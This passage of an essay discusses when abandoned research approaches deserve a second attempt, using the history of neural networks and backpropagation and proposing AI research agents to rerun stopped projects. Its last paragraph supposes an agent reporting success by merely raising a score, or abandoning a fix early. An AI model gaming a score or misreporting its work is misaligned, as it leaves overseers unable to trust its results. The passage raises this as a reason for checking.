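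Researchers already knew that networks with another layer could do this task easily, but nobody had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert had shown that a single layer could not do everything, and they suspected that adding layers would turn out to be "sterile". They called this suspicion an intuitive judgement and said it was important to find out whether it was right.

The guess was wrong. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which works out how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error, so that training can adjust all of them. Companies now use backpropagation to train language models with many layers.

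According to the sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, several groups had run into difficulties with neural networks and moved to other work before the pessimistic book on the subject appeared. The book later became the official explanation for the decline. The popular story is that it stopped a promising field for more than a decade, but research continued outside the mainstream, with Stephen Grossberg in the United States, Teuvo Kohonen in Finland, and Shun'ichi Amari and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan.

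The people who left also may not have made a bad decision. The network that won over many computer-vision researchers in 2012 was trained on about 1.2 million labelled images using powerful graphics chips, and researchers in 1969 had neither. Someone who wanted useful results within ten years may have been right to work on something else, even if they wrongly believed that larger networks would never work.

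But some of the delay was probably avoidable. Seppo Linnainmaa published the mathematical method behind backpropagation in 1970, and Paul Werbos developed a version of it in his 1974 doctoral thesis. If more people had still been trying to train networks with several layers, somebody might have used these ideas sooner. So the case is a better argument against everyone leaving than against most people leaving. The first few people who stay with an unpopular approach may improve its chances more than the next 50 would, and they preserve knowledge of it. The case is no reason to expect any particular abandoned approach to recover, because people rarely write about the ones that didn't.

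Some of the early work was useful long before the revival. In 1960, Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff invented a learning rule for a device much like the perceptron, and engineers later used it to remove echoes and noise from telephone signals. Such by-products are evidence that the researchers were competent and had found something real. In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI similar credit for writing in depth about the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention. But a useful by-product is weak evidence that the original plan would have worked. For example, echo cancellation did not show that anyone could train a network with several layers.

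### A second attempt by people who still believe

The researchers best placed to check a judgement of failure are often those who disagree with it. They know the method, have ideas for fixing it, and will work on it for longer than a sceptic would. If they make a serious attempt and still fail, that is stronger evidence than a sceptic's failure, because nobody can accuse them of not trying. Their successes deserve more suspicion, since they may choose easy tasks or stop looking for mistakes once they get the answer they wanted. Somebody else should therefore choose the test, and ideally a sceptic should repeat any success.

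People who believe in an approach can also keep pursuing it forever, which was Feyerabend's complaint. A funder could ask them which assumption they are dropping and what they expect to be able to do in a year that the first team could not. If they miss that target and ask for another year on the same terms, their research programme is what Lakatos called degenerating. They may still be right, but other people have less reason to fund them.

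AI research agents could make second attempts much less work where a computer can run the experiment and score the result. A team could give an agent the code from a project that stopped in 2022, replace the project's small model with a current one, and find out within days whether the original problem remains. Redwood's injury classifier would be a good candidate because Redwood published its data and blamed part of the failure on the size of its models.

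An agent's result would need the same checks as a person's. If the agent reports success, somebody has to check that it solved the problem and did not just find a way to raise the score. If it reports failure, it may have run the experiment badly, or given up on a fix that someone who believed in the approach would have kept trying. Conceptual work may have no score, so people would still have to read the agent's work and decide whether it had made progress.
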